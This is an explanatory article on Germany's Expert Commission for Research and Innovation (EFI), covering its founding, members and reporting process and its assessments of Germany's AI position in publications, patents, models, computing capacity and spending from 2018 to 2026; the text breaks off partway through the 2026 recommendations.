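# Germany's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI) and its assessments of AI

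## What the commission is, who has led it and how its reports are made

The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation, EFI) is a group of six professors who advise the German federal government on research and innovation policy. Each year they give the government a report, the Gutachten, on how well Germany produces new knowledge and turns it into products, companies and growth. They compare the country with its competitors and with its own past, and they recommend changes that the government is not obliged to adopt.

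Several of these reports since 2018 have dealt with artificial intelligence, most fully those of 2024 and 2026. The EFI's view of AI matters chiefly because the federal government itself requests this outside opinion and then passes it on to parliament. In the press release announcing a change of chair (EFI, 2025), Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, counted AI among the topics that the commission took up and that are now priorities of the High-Tech Agenda (Hightech Agenda Deutschland), the government's current technology programme. Compliments are usual on such occasions, so her words are weak evidence of the commission's influence. In its *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2026* (2026), the commission judged Germany relatively weak in AI and microelectronics, less in research than in developing and applying the technology.

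### Mandate and founding date

Before 2006 the government reported on German research itself, with a general report every four years, a data update in between and a yearly report on technological performance. The then governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, wanted to separate facts from political judgement more clearly. The research committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, unanimously backed their motion in *Informatives Berichtswesen als Grundlage einer guten Forschungs- und Technologiepolitik* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2006). The motion called for an independent group of renowned scientists to write and take responsibility for the reports from 2008 onwards. The plan was a full report every second year and a short one in the years between, though the EFI has in practice reported annually.

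The Bundestag adopted the motion on 22 June 2006, and the EFI dates from 23 August 2006, when the federal government decided to set it up. The EFI's *Mission statement* gives the August date, and the government named the same decision as the commission's legal basis when members of the Bundestag asked (Bundesregierung, 2019). The EFI's English home page dates its establishment to a government decision of 2011, most likely through confusion with the amendment of 26 January 2011, which the government listed alongside the original decision. The commission's press releases date its advisory work from 2008, the year of its first report.

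The EFI was created by a government decision, which is a less secure basis than a statute. The Council of Economic Experts, Germany's best-known advisory body, has had its own law since 1963. The EFI has no end date, but the government could dissolve it and would then have to provide the Bundestag with reports from another source.

The founding decision requires the commission to analyse the structures, trends, performance and prospects of the German research and innovation system, over time and against other countries, to assess questions of particular importance and to make recommendations. The commission kept the old report on technological performance's practice of using indicators. A typical one is R&D intensity, which is research and development spending by the state and companies divided by gross domestic product. The first report, *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer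 Leistungsfähigkeit 2008* by Achleitner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2008), gives Germany's figure for 2006 as 2.53 per cent, against 2.62 in the United States and 3.82 in Sweden.

The same report defines an innovation as a technical, organisational or social novelty that someone has put into practice or at least tried to. This definition helps to explain the later verdicts on AI, because by this standard a country can publish a great deal of AI research and still do badly.

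### Chairs and members

Dietmar Harhoff, who studies innovation and entrepreneurship at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, was the first chair. Achleitner and colleagues list him as chair in 2008, and he handed over the post in May 2019. The institute's *Dietmar Harhoff hands over the Chair of the Commission of Experts* (16 May 2019) looks back on twelve years of advice, which puts the start of the work in 2007.

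His successor, Uwe Cantner of the University of Jena, is a microeconomist who works on innovation. He joined the commission in December 2015 and became chair in May or June 2019. An older EFI list of members, *Prof. Dr. Irene Bertschek (Vice Chair)*, gives May, while the 2025 press release gives June.

Irene Bertschek has chaired the EFI since August 2025. After Cantner's time on the commission ran out, the remaining members elected her unanimously, with Carolin Häussler as deputy. The EFI announced the result on 6 August. Bertschek heads the digital economy research unit at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and holds a chair at the University of Giessen. According to the EFI's *Members of the Commission of Experts*, she uses company-level data to study how digitalisation affects firms' productivity and innovation. Häussler, of the University of Passau, studies how research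 findings become technologies and start-ups.

Four others signed the 2026 report:

- Guido Bünstorf (University of Kassel) studies the economics of innovation, science and higher education.
- Joachim Henkel (Technical University of Munich) works on patents, standards and open innovation, including open-source AI. He joined in September 2025.
- Christoph M. Schmidt (RWI, an economic research institute, and Ruhr University Bochum) holds a chair in economic policy and applied econometrics.
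- Friederike Welter (Institut für Mittelstandsforschung, or IfM, in Bonn and University of Siegen) studies small and medium-sized companies and entrepreneurship.

The membership has since changed. On 5 October 2026, the economics faculty of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich reported Oliver Falck's appointment in *Oliver Falck joins the German Federal Government’s Commission of Experts* (2026), without saying whose seat he took. Members serve for four years, and two terms had been due to end that August, since the federal cabinet appointed Bünstorf and Welter on 10 August 2022, as the IfM Bonn's *Appointment of Professor Welter to EFI* (2022) shows. Members can stay longer, and Bertschek and Häussler have both served since 1 May 2019. The federal government told the Bundestag that it chooses the members of the research ministry's advisory bodies case by case, on grounds such as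 scientific reputation and expertise.

All six signatories of the 2026 report are economists or management scholars. Their training equips them to judge whether companies adopt AI, whether venture capital reaches start-ups, how to interpret patent counts and whether a subsidy is likely to change anyone's behaviour. It does not equip them to judge how capable or safe a particular model is, so the commission has to rely on outside expertise for technical questions. The founding decision asks the commission to combine economics and the social sciences with engineering and the natural sciences, yet none of the six is a computer scientist. Henkel comes closest, with a first degree in theoretical physics.

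### How a report comes about

The founding decision leaves the choice of topics open, and the commission takes some of them from the government's programme. Its 2026 report begins with current policy: the High-Tech Agenda, security research, European research funding and the 28th regime, a proposed single EU legal framework that companies could choose instead of the 27 national ones. Three longer chapters follow, on the Mittelstand (companies whose owners also manage them), universities and AI. The members said they returned to AI because it is developing quickly and has a wide range of uses.

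The commission consults outside experts to fill gaps in its own knowledge. In the 2026 report, the EFI thanks more than 130 people by name for their expertise, among them the computer scientists Antonio Krüger and Philipp Slusallek, Lucilla Sioli of the European Commission, and both Cantner and Falck. It notes that they do not necessarily share its positions. Some of them have a stake in the outcome, though this does not make the advice wrong. For example, the list includes Rafael Laguna de la Vera, founding director of SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovations, and the EFI recommends either expanding SPRIND for defence purposes or founding a separate agency.

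The commission also pays for outside studies. According to the EFI's *Office tasks*, its Berlin office puts them out to tender, contracts research institutes, coordinates their work and incorporates the main findings into the report. Some studies supply indicators and others cover a priority topic, as the study by Weber and colleagues does for AI. The reports also draw on surveys. One from September 2025, used in the chapter on security research, found that 15.9 per cent of manufacturing companies offered products or services in the security and defence sectors and that a further 6.1 per cent planned to, according to the Universität Passau's *EFI Report 2026* (2026).

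A small group drafts the reports. Besides the six members, the 2026 report lists nine people in the office and seven assistants at the members' own institutes. The office prepares the commission's regular meetings and follows up on them.

The commission hands over its report in February. Bertschek and her colleagues signed the foreword to the 2026 report on 11 February and presented the report to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Research Minister Bär the same day (ZEW, *EFI Report Presented to German Chancellor*). Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, received the 2024 report on 28 February of that year, the date of the EFI's *Transformationsorientierte F&I-Politik* (2024).

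The research ministry then forwards the report to the Bundestag. In 2026 it did so in a letter dated 26 February, which still cited the decision of June 2006, and the Bundestag published the text as a parliamentary paper on 2 March. The Bundestag's research committee discusses the report. The committee has 30 members and counts AI among its subjects, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Forschung, Technologie, Raumfahrt und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025). It held a hearing in March 2024.

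### Power, money and the government's reply

The commission's advice is not binding. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2019 how the research ministry decides whether to take up the advice of its expert bodies, the federal government answered that the ministry takes note of every recommendation and uses it case by case. It also declined to measure the bodies' benefit uniformly, arguing that independent advisers should not be subject to control. In October 2026 it told parliament that the EFI makes an important contribution to evidence-based research policy (Deutscher Bundestag, *Die Rolle der EFI für deutsche Forschungspolitik*, 2026).

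More specific claims come from the commission's own side. When Harhoff left, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition listed recommendations that had influenced policy since 2008, among them a target of 3.5 per cent for R&D intensity, tax incentives for research and an agency for disruptive innovation. The commission recommended a tax incentive in its first report, in 2008, but Germany did not introduce its research allowance until 2020. By 2026 the EFI was asking for simpler application forms. Business associations had also pressed for the allowance for years, so it is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves.

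The federal government said in 2019 that funds for the research ministry's expert bodies normally come from programme management costs in the ministry's budget. It gave no separate figure for the EFI. The commission's office was at the Technical University of Berlin in 2008. Since September 2011 it has belonged organisationally to the statistics arm of the Stifterverband, an association of companies and foundations that promotes science. This keeps the staff at some distance from the ministry, but the government appoints the commission's members and is the main target of their criticism.

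The government's duty to reply to the reports rests more on parliamentary custom than on law. The motion of 2006 asked for government statements only on the short reports planned for the years in between, and a Bundestag resolution of this kind does not legally bind the government. In 2008 the government nevertheless promised a response within three months. It published its response to the 2011 report together with the report itself in *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2011* (2011), and it also answered the 2015 report in writing. The 2026 report went to the Bundestag without an accompanying statement.

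### The terms of the AI assessments

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code. Much of it runs on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. A chatbot, a tool for summarising contracts and a programming assistant may all use the same foundation model. Few companies try to train one because it takes a great deal of computing capacity and money, but thousands can build applications. A country may therefore do well at training models and badly at building applications, or the reverse, so an assessment has to cover both.

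Technological sovereignty means being able to make and develop a technology oneself, or to obtain it without one-sided dependence on another economy. Germany can therefore count as sovereign in a technology that its companies buy entirely from abroad, as long as they could turn to suppliers in several economies, so that no single economy could cut Germany off. The members of the EFI were referring to this danger when they wrote, in the foreword to the 2026 report, of often one-sided dependence on suppliers from the United States or China.

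Digital sovereignty is technological sovereignty in digital technology, and it includes control of data and security. A hospital that could immediately replace its AI supplier but couldn't control where its patients' records go would still lack digital sovereignty.

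## What the reports said about AI from 2018 to 2025

### From autonomous systems to key technologies

The commission's 2018 report, published while Dietmar Harhoff was chair, contained a chapter on autonomous systems, which are machines such as self-driving cars that carry out a task without a person controlling each step. The commission also urged the federal government to draw up a national AI strategy, which the government adopted in November 2018 and updated in 2020. According to the OECD, Germany was among the first countries to have such a strategy, and the strategy's aims were responsible growth and competitiveness.

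By 2022, with Uwe Cantner as chair, the commission was treating AI as one of several key technologies that many other industries depend on. It now asked whether Germany had technological sovereignty in these technologies, and it saw the country's weaknesses mainly in the digital ones. On 13 March 2024, all six members answered questions from the Bundestag's research committee. The Bundestag's *Wort-/Kurzprotokoll der 66. Sitzung* (2024) records Cantner saying that earlier reports had already found that Germany was not doing so well in AI.

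### The diagnosis of 2024

The 2024 report was the first with a full chapter on AI since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The EFI wrote in its summary that China and the United States led in AI development, while Germany and Europe followed at a great distance and risked falling further behind. The Stifterverband's press release on the report, *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), had a headline calling for the race to catch up to begin.

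The commission worried more about dependence than about Germany's rank. It argued that the country would lose technological sovereignty if it had to obtain AI from one or two foreign economies, and it considered this sovereignty an important condition for preserving European values in the development and use of AI. The claim about values is the weaker one, because the EU can also defend its values by law. Its AI Act, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, applies to foreign suppliers that sell in Europe. Dependence becomes a problem for values mainly when a supplier would rather withdraw than comply and Europe has no replacement.

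In the committee, Laura Kraft of the Greens asked what Germany's strengths were, given that China dominated scientific publications on AI and the United States dominated patents. Irene Bertschek, then deputy chair, answered that six AI competence centres gave the country a broad base in fundamental research and that this research could keep up in quality. She said Germany was at a disadvantage in computing capacity and above all in data infrastructure, where it trailed other EU countries as well as China and the United States. She did not answer Kraft's question about how international cooperation could help.

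Bertschek and Cantner both said that Germany trained good people who then left. Cantner told the committee that in Silicon Valley's AI companies every third person in the room was German. The commission's migration data only partly support this anecdote. Carolin Häussler reported that 38 per cent of AI researchers were internationally mobile, against 30 per cent of researchers on average, but this does not show which way they moved. Across all subjects, more publishing scientists were coming to Germany than leaving, a reversal of what the commission had found in 2014. Guido Bünstorf added that those who left had stronger publication records on average, and that Germany had a net loss of researchers to the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. When Stephan Seiter of the liberal FDP asked for a breakdown by subject, Bünstorf could not give one on the spot. Publication data would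 in any case miss people who stop publishing once they join a company, the group Cantner was describing.

Häussler was more optimistic about attracting top researchers. The Emmy Noether Programme, which lets early-career researchers lead their own groups, brought in three times as many mobile scientists as average positions did, and ten times as many returning Germans. She concluded that good posts attract good people and that the bottleneck was immigration procedure, which she wanted fully digitised.

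### What companies said about using AI

For the 2024 report, the commission also surveyed companies as potential users of AI. Bertschek told the committee that companies were already using AI and that many planned to use it. According to the Stifterverband press release, companies hesitated because of concerns and uncertainty.

Seiter asked Bertschek what was holding companies back besides a lack of skilled workers. She answered that many did not yet know what they would do with AI, saw no benefit in it and worried about the risks. A shortage of skilled staff or know-how was a further obstacle. She proposed offering advice and worked examples from other companies, and bringing established companies together with AI start-ups to share know-how. Such advice helps companies that see no use for AI much more than those that see one but have nobody free to work on it.

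### The advice of 2024

The commission put basic research first so that Germany could compete when new variants or generations of the technology arrived. Bertschek gave similar reasoning when Holger Mann of the SPD asked whether the commission was recommending a kind of intelligent specialisation built around start-ups. She answered that Germany, unlike the United States, had no big IT companies and so needed an AI ecosystem of start-ups, research institutes and established companies. With the right conditions, it might then be at the very front next time. Meanwhile, it should build applications where it already had good data, as in mechanical engineering, production and health.

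The weakness of this plan is that the next wave may favour whoever led the last one, because companies that already own large computing centres can also use them to try out new methods. The commission recognised at least part of the problem, since it also called for powerful computing capacity so that developers could build the next generation of foundation models safely. Häussler warned the committee that German companies could otherwise lose the profit from their own data. A machine builder, for example, may have excellent records of how its machines behave, but if only suppliers outside Europe offer the computing capacity and the foundation models, they can charge for access and keep much of the gain.

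This was also her argument for open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for others to run and adapt. A company that can choose from several open models depends less on any one supplier. The commission wanted the government to support open-source initiatives and fund programmes to make such models more secure. The security funding is sensible because nobody can recall a model once it is public. The commission also asked for research into what open-source AI contributes to the ecosystem, and for evaluation alongside any support measures. In the report's summary, open-source AI is the only part of AI policy for which the members asked for such an evaluation.

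The commission told the government to continue the data measures it had begun and to release more of its own data. Parliament had already passed a law on the use of health data but had not yet passed a planned research data law, and the federal states interpreted data protection rules differently. On skills, the commission wanted suitable courses in schools, universities and vocational training. Because education is largely a matter for the states, it asked the federal government only to work towards such courses.

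The European Parliament approved the AI Act on the day of the committee hearing. The EFI recommended adjusting the Act over time as regulators learned from applying it, but did not ask for it to be stopped or rewritten. It also recommended limiting paperwork for companies and starting the Act's regulatory sandboxes as soon as possible. A regulatory sandbox is a protected setting in which a company tries out an innovation under supervision while the authorities find out whether their rules work. Its legal basis is usually an experimentation clause, which allows an authority to grant controlled exceptions from a law.

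In its comments on a German sandbox law then in preparation, the commission said these clauses should be as broad as possible, because a clause written for one project soon no longer fits any project. A broad clause gives the authority more discretion, so the safeguards depend on how well that authority supervises the trial.

### Two objections in the committee

Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, doubted that the commission took basic research seriously enough. He had counted 119 uses of "transformation" and "transformative" in the report and five of "basic research". He also put the shortfall in the education and research budget at about two billion euros and asked how the government could save that much without losing research. Cantner replied that basic research has to run continuously and that he would not cut it, but he advised against trying to solve every problem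 with more money. He said the government could also deregulate or reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Jarzombek found it remarkable that the cuts did not seem to trouble the commission. Seiter, whose party was in government, objected that the size of a cut depends on whether one compares with the budget during the pandemic or before it.

Word count is a poor measure of priorities, and basic research came first among the AI recommendations. Jarzombek's point about money was stronger. The summary does not estimate the cost of any of the AI recommendations, though several are expensive, and Cantner left the budgeting to specialists outside the commission.

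Petra Sitte of the Left Party objected to the 2024 report's recommendation to rethink the strict separation of military and civilian research and end it where that made sense. She feared that military thinking would spread through research and push aside the common good and open access to publicly funded results. Cantner replied that the commission took as given the government's decision to spend more on defence. If the armed forces and civilian researchers each developed much the same AI system, for example, he said taxpayers would pay for it twice. The two could share much of the work before their needs diverged and secrecy rules applied. He told Jarzombek that the first practical step was to list the technologies with both military and civilian uses, including AI, and look for projects that several ministries were funding at once.

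Michael Kaufmann of the AfD asked about civil clauses, which commit many German universities to civilian research only. Cantner thought universities should reconsider them because they dated from a time when military research meant things like chemical weapons, whereas AI also has civilian uses. His argument about duplicate spending is plausible, but it does not fully answer Sitte. The commission wanted both open models and shared military development, and these goals conflict once work becomes secret. Cantner acknowledged that work has to become secret at some point, but he did not say where that point would lie for AI.

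### The 2025 report and the government's replies

The government replied to the 2024 report in its general report on research and innovation, the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2024. According to a notice published by the Bundesrat (2024), the chamber of the federal states, the government report's main message was that the German system was performing strongly, with record research and development spending of about 121.4 billion euros in 2022. This judgement and the commission's criticism can both be true, because the commission's complaint about AI concerned the results of research rather than the amount spent on it.

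In *K3* (2024), a paper for a research summit, EFI again used AI as its example to examine how competitive Germany and Europe are in research and innovation generally.

In its 2025 report, the commission reviewed the outgoing government's term in a sharper tone than before. It said that Germany was falling further behind in key technologies and that the main fault of research policy was slowness. The government had not carried out some of the projects it had announced, including a national data institute and the research data law that the commission had asked for the year before. The commission's criticism had shifted somewhat since 2018, from calling for a strategy to mostly asking the government to finish what it had announced.

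A new government responded to the report on 12 February 2026, about a year after its publication and one day after the commission handed over its next one. In its statement, the Bundesregierung (2026) presented the High-Tech Agenda as its response to growing technological competition and stressed that the cabinet had adopted the agenda on 30 July 2025, less than 100 days after the government took office.

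### What became of the strategy's money

The commission returned to the 2018 AI strategy in *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), the AI chapter of that year's EFI report. The strategy had a budget of about five billion euros for 2018 to 2025. By the end of 2024, the government had used only 2.8 billion of it, or 56 per cent, for concrete projects. The figure is consistent with the complaint about slowness, but it does not show whether ministries approved projects too slowly or received too few good applications.

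The EFI found no reliable evaluation of what effects the 2.8 billion had. Its 2024 report made the same complaint about research and innovation programmes in general, based on 81 evaluations of programmes run by the economics and research ministries. Cantner told the committee that very few of these met current methodological standards, and that some reported effects their methods could not establish. All 81 reported positive effects and none reported negative ones, which he said contradicted all scientific experience. He added that the newer evaluations tended to be better than the older ones.

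An evaluation can show cause and effect only if it includes a good estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Usually this means comparing companies that received money with similar ones that did not. The share of German companies using AI rose from 11.6 per cent in 2023 to 26.0 per cent in 2025, but chatbots also became cheap and familiar everywhere in those years, so much of the rise might have happened without federal money. A ministry could better estimate the effect of its funding by comparing companies whose applications narrowly succeeded with those whose applications narrowly failed. Other parts of the strategy, such as research centres, may have no suitable comparison group. Cantner accepted that the method does not work everywhere, but wanted ministries to justify each exception and monitor those programmes properly instead.

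The commission proposed writing causal analysis into the contracts for evaluations, giving evaluators better access to data and publishing every study. Cantner went further in the committee and suggested that no programme should start until the ministry's own evaluation experts had approved the plan for measuring its effects. Bünstorf told the committee that it is typically too late to think about comparison groups once a programme has run, so the timing matters for the roughly 1.5 billion euros that the High-Tech Agenda provides for AI.

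## How the 2026 report measures Germany's position in AI

In the AI chapter of its 2026 report, EFI called Germany and the EU strong in research, middling in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products. It based this assessment on counts of publications, patent applications and AI models. The chapter also gives figures on companies, business use, computing capacity and spending.

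Much of the data comes from *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026), a study that the commission paid for. It compares publications, patents and companies across countries. The AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna and Fraunhofer ISI in Karlsruhe carried out the study and take sole responsibility for the results. The EFI had no influence on the text. For data on models, business use and money, the commission used other sources.

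### Publications

Weber and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for keywords from 18 fields of AI. They included journal articles, conference papers, reviews, letters and notes. For 2024 they found 14,415 publications from Germany, which put Germany fifth behind China (126,784), the United States (52,821), India (51,593) and the United Kingdom (17,626). The EU as a whole had 63,122, about a fifth more than the United States.

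A paper counts in full for every country where one of its authors works, so an article by researchers in Munich and Boston adds one to both countries' totals. This favours countries whose researchers often work with foreign colleagues. In 2023, 52 per cent of Germany's AI papers had a co-author abroad, compared with 45 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in China. If each country received only its share of a joint paper, China's lead over Germany would probably be larger.

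A bigger problem is that the count does not measure quality. Researchers usually judge quality by citations, but most AI papers are so recent that hardly anyone has had time to cite them. EFI acknowledged this in an endnote. Its praise for German research in this chapter is therefore based on the number of papers.

At most about a third of German AI papers appear in engineering journals, compared with roughly half or more in China, India and South Korea. Weber and colleagues take this as a sign that German researchers do a good deal of fundamental work and can develop original methods. However, a journal's subject is only a rough guide to originality, and China still publishes about ten times as many of these more fundamental papers as Germany. Germany's clearest specialism is robotics, the subject of more than 3 per cent of its AI papers, a similar share to Japan and Italy.

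Generative AI accounted for 13.4 per cent of German AI publications in 2024, compared with 16.9 per cent in the United States, 15.3 per cent in Italy and 8.7 per cent in China. Despite its lower share, China published 10,982 papers on generative AI, while Germany published 1,935. The order of the countries is not certain, because although these percentages match the paper counts in the study, a separate ranking in the same study places Germany ahead of Italy and puts China at about 6 per cent.

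### Patents

The EFI counted transnational patent applications, meaning inventions filed through the World Intellectual Property Organization's PCT procedure or at the European Patent Office. This leaves out inventions that companies want to protect only in their home country, which makes the comparison between countries fairer. From 2020 to 2022, 1,709 such applications on AI came from Germany. The United States and China had far more, Japan and South Korea also had many more, and the United Kingdom had slightly fewer.

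Most of the German applications came from large industrial companies such as Siemens, Bosch, Siemens Healthcare, Volkswagen and Bayer. At most of these companies, AI made up less than 10 per cent of their transnational patent applications, but at Siemens Healthcare it made up 25.7 per cent. German companies therefore seem to patent AI mainly as part of products they already make, such as scanners or cars.

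The figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and nearly all of these applications date from before the release of ChatGPT. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so complete data always arrive late. Patent data also leave out much of what AI developers do, since a company can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

### Notable models

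For models, the commission used a list kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation. A model counts as notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Other publications have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- It cost more than one million dollars to train, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.
- More than one million people use it each month.
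- Its performance matches the state of the art.

EFI counted 24 notable models from the EU between 2023 and 2025, including eleven from France and nine from Germany. The United States led by a wide margin, with China second. With numbers this small, two or three extra models would noticeably change Germany's position. The count also gives a specialised translation model the same weight as a general-purpose model with millions of users.

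Most of the notable German models came from research institutions, so the commission's description of this indicator as close to the market fits Germany poorly. These institutions often worked with American partners, as the Technical University of Berlin did with Google, but none worked with organisations in other EU countries. DeepL, deepset and Bosch were the only German companies on the list. A low count therefore shows that Germany trains few notable models, not necessarily that it makes few good products.

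Model size is another measure of the gap. Teuken-7B, a publicly funded model from a project of two Fraunhofer institutes, has seven billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. According to the EFI, leading commercial models have more than 500 billion. In Europe, the French company Mistral came closest with Mistral Large 3, which has up to 675 billion. Smaller models are cheaper to run and can be good enough for a narrow task, so the number of parameters indicates a developer's ambition better than a model's usefulness.

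### Companies and business use

Weber and colleagues took the number of AI companies from Crunchbase, a commercial database, in February 2025. They found 1,980 in Germany, more than in any other EU country. Germany ranked seventh in the world, behind the United States (21,719), China (4,500), India (4,286), the United Kingdom (3,985), Canada (2,318) and Japan (2,302).

The broad definition covers companies that develop AI and companies for whose products AI matters, so both SAP and a start-up selling a health chatbot based on another company's model count as AI companies. EFI pointed out that the database is also biased towards the United States, and a simple count ignores how large or successful the companies are. Uneven coverage has less effect on shares within a country. Companies under five years old made up 31.3 per cent of German AI companies, almost the same as in the United States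 (32.9 per cent) and more than in the EU as a whole (27.7 per cent). Germany seems to found AI companies at a reasonable rate for the number it has, but these shares do not show whether the companies grow.

For business use, the commission relied on Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys companies with ten or more employees. The rise from 11.6 per cent in 2023 to 26.0 per cent in 2025 put Germany eighth in the EU. Denmark led with 42.0 per cent, followed by Finland with 37.8 and Sweden with 35.0. Large German companies used AI far more often than small ones, but Germany was above the EU average in every size group:

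| Employees | Germany, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it uses at least one of eight technologies, which range from software that analyses text to machines that move by themselves. The survey does not measure how much a company uses them, so an office where a few people draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as a factory where an AI agent checks the stock, forecasts demand and orders parts on its own. The EFI therefore read the figures as a general trend and drew no conclusions about the quality of use.

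Measured AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. In a separate survey for the commission, 55.7 per cent of manufacturing companies used generative AI in 2025, up from 28.1 per cent in 2023. In the information economy, the share rose from 45.2 to 73.7 per cent. These figures are much higher than Eurostat's 26.0 per cent for all kinds of AI, partly because the survey counted every company in which at least some employees used the technology.

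### Computing capacity

Computing centres use many different chips, so the commission converted their capacity into H100 equivalents. The H100 is a processor that Nvidia has sold since 2022, mainly for training AI. A centre with 1,000 chips that are each twice as powerful as an H100 has 2,000 H100 equivalents.

EFI put Germany's publicly documented capacity in 2025 at about 26,000 by this measure. It estimated that American capacity was about six times China's and that every European country was orders of magnitude below the leaders. The figures again come from Epoch AI, whose data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large computing centres, so the commission advised readers to use them to compare countries and not as exact totals.

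Even the comparison has some bias, and better data might make Germany look worse. Epoch AI finds public supercomputers more easily than private centres, which favours countries like Germany, where the state runs most of the AI capacity. It probably underestimates US capacity because it misses many of the chips that companies such as Google design for their own use, and Chinese capacity because China publishes very little about its centres.

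The German total depends heavily on one site. The AI factory at Jülich, a public centre built around the supercomputer JUPITER, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. If both figures use the same method, that is more than 90 per cent of the documented national capacity. Jülich is large for a centre of its kind. The European think tank interface put the upper limit for the EU's AI factories at 25,000 each, and the one in Bologna has about 6,000. But EU state aid rules allow companies to use publicly run capacity only for early-stage research, before they compete with a product, so a German company can't simply rent time at Jülich to run a commercial AI service.

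Private capacity has grown since the EFI finished its report. The commission listed a Deutsche Telekom centre in Munich as an announced project with an estimated 20,000 H100 equivalents. The centre opened in February 2026 and serves companies, researchers and public authorities, according to Euro Security's *Germany’s first AI factory for industry goes into operation in Munich* (2026). If the estimate is right, it raises Germany's documented capacity by about three quarters, to roughly 46,000 H100 equivalents. The retail group Schwarz plans a centre with up to 100,000 chips but has not said which type, so the EFI could not convert the number to H100 equivalents.

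These additions are still small compared with what Germany may need. In a report on options for the federal government, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer estimated that using AI in some parts of the economy and administration would take 850,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, and using it in all parts would take 3.4 million. The first figure is about 33 times the documented capacity of 2025, although the real gap is smaller because Germany also has centres that Epoch AI did not record.

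### Spending and venture capital

The spending figures are OECD estimates for 2023. The OECD took national accounts data on research, software, databases and equipment, and multiplied each category by the estimated share that went into AI. The figures include some spending that statisticians don't normally count as investment.

The EU spent about 130 billion euros, or 0.75 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and the United States 310 billion, or 1.22 per cent. For Germany, the commission gave about 20 billion euros in the text and 22.1 billion in the chart, along with a share of 0.53 per cent of GDP. The other figures in the chapter show which amount fits:

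- EU GDP: 130 billion ÷ 0.0075 ≈ 17,330 billion euros
- German GDP, at 24 per cent of that: ≈ 4,160 billion euros
- Share with the chart's figure: 22.1 ÷ 4,160 ≈ 0.53 per cent
- Share with the text's figure: 20 ÷ 4,160 ≈ 0.48 per cent

The chart's figure is the right one to use, and the 20 billion in the text is a loose rounding.

Research and development made up 49 per cent of German AI spending, against 29 per cent in the United States. Germany spent about 0.26 per cent of GDP on AI research and development, more than the EU average of 0.19 per cent but less than the American 0.35 per cent. It spent about 0.27 per cent on data and equipment, compared with 0.56 per cent in the EU and 0.87 per cent in the United States. Germany's shortfall against the EU average is therefore entirely in data and equipment. The commission added that the gap with the United States widened in 2025, when American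 investment rose much faster.

The venture capital figures are more recent but less informative about Germany, because they combine all EU countries. In 2025, EU investors put 13.1 billion dollars into AI companies, compared with 119.8 billion from American investors, 19.4 billion from British investors and 16.3 billion from Chinese investors. Companies in the EU received 13.8 billion, of which 53 per cent came from EU investors and 31 per cent from the United States. EU investors therefore put more than 40 per cent of their AI money into companies outside the EU.

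The data cover only money moving among the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Canada, so they leave out investors from places such as Japan or the Gulf states. They also exclude what large technology companies spend on their own computing centres.

### Does the verdict fit the figures?

Germany's rankings give little support to the commission's description of the country as strong, then middling, then weak. Germany came fifth in both publications and patents, fifth at best in notable models (the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France all had more), and seventh in companies.

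A direct comparison with the United States supports the verdict better. The United States has about four times Germany's population and, on the figures above, about six times its GDP.

| Indicator | Germany | United States | US figure as a multiple of Germany's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 14,415 | 52,821 | 3.7 |
| Publications on generative AI, 2024 | 1,935 | 8,936 | 4.6 |
| AI research spending, 2023 | €10.8 billion | €90 billion | 8 |
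| AI companies, February 2025 | 1,980 | 21,719 | 11 |
| AI spending on data and equipment, 2023 | €11.3 billion | €220 billion | 20 |

Per capita, Germany publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States, but it has far fewer AI companies and spends much less on the equipment they need. Some of the gap in companies, though probably not all, comes from Crunchbase's better coverage of the United States.

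The verdict is weakest on products, because the chapter has no figure for sales of German AI products. The nearest substitute is the EU's 148 billion euro deficit in services trade with the United States in 2024. Many of those services are digital, but the total covers much more than AI and does not show Germany's share.

Elsewhere in the report, the commission wrote that Germany was weak at applying AI. The Eurostat figures place Germany behind the Nordic and Benelux countries but ahead of the EU average. They don't include the United States or China, the two countries the commission worries about most, so the commission has not shown that Germany trails them in applying AI.

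## What the 2026 report recommends and what has followed

The commission considered Germany weak at building AI models and earning money with them, so most of its advice concerns the computing centres, data, capital and large market that companies need to do so. It wanted the federal government to pursue much of this through the EU. In EFI's press release on the report, *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), Christoph M. Schmidt argued that Germany could succeed only together with its European partners. The commission wanted France and Germany to take a leading role. It also wanted closer cooperation with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea to build a third AI hub alongside the United States and China.

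### A tenth of the world's computing capacity

EFI recommended that the EU provide 10 to 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity within five years. The recommendation includes neither the EU's present share nor a cost. The difficulty of meeting the target depends mostly on how fast the rest of the world adds capacity. If world capacity grows g-fold and the EU's share today is s, EU capacity has to grow by a factor of g × 0.10 ÷ s to reach the lower figure.

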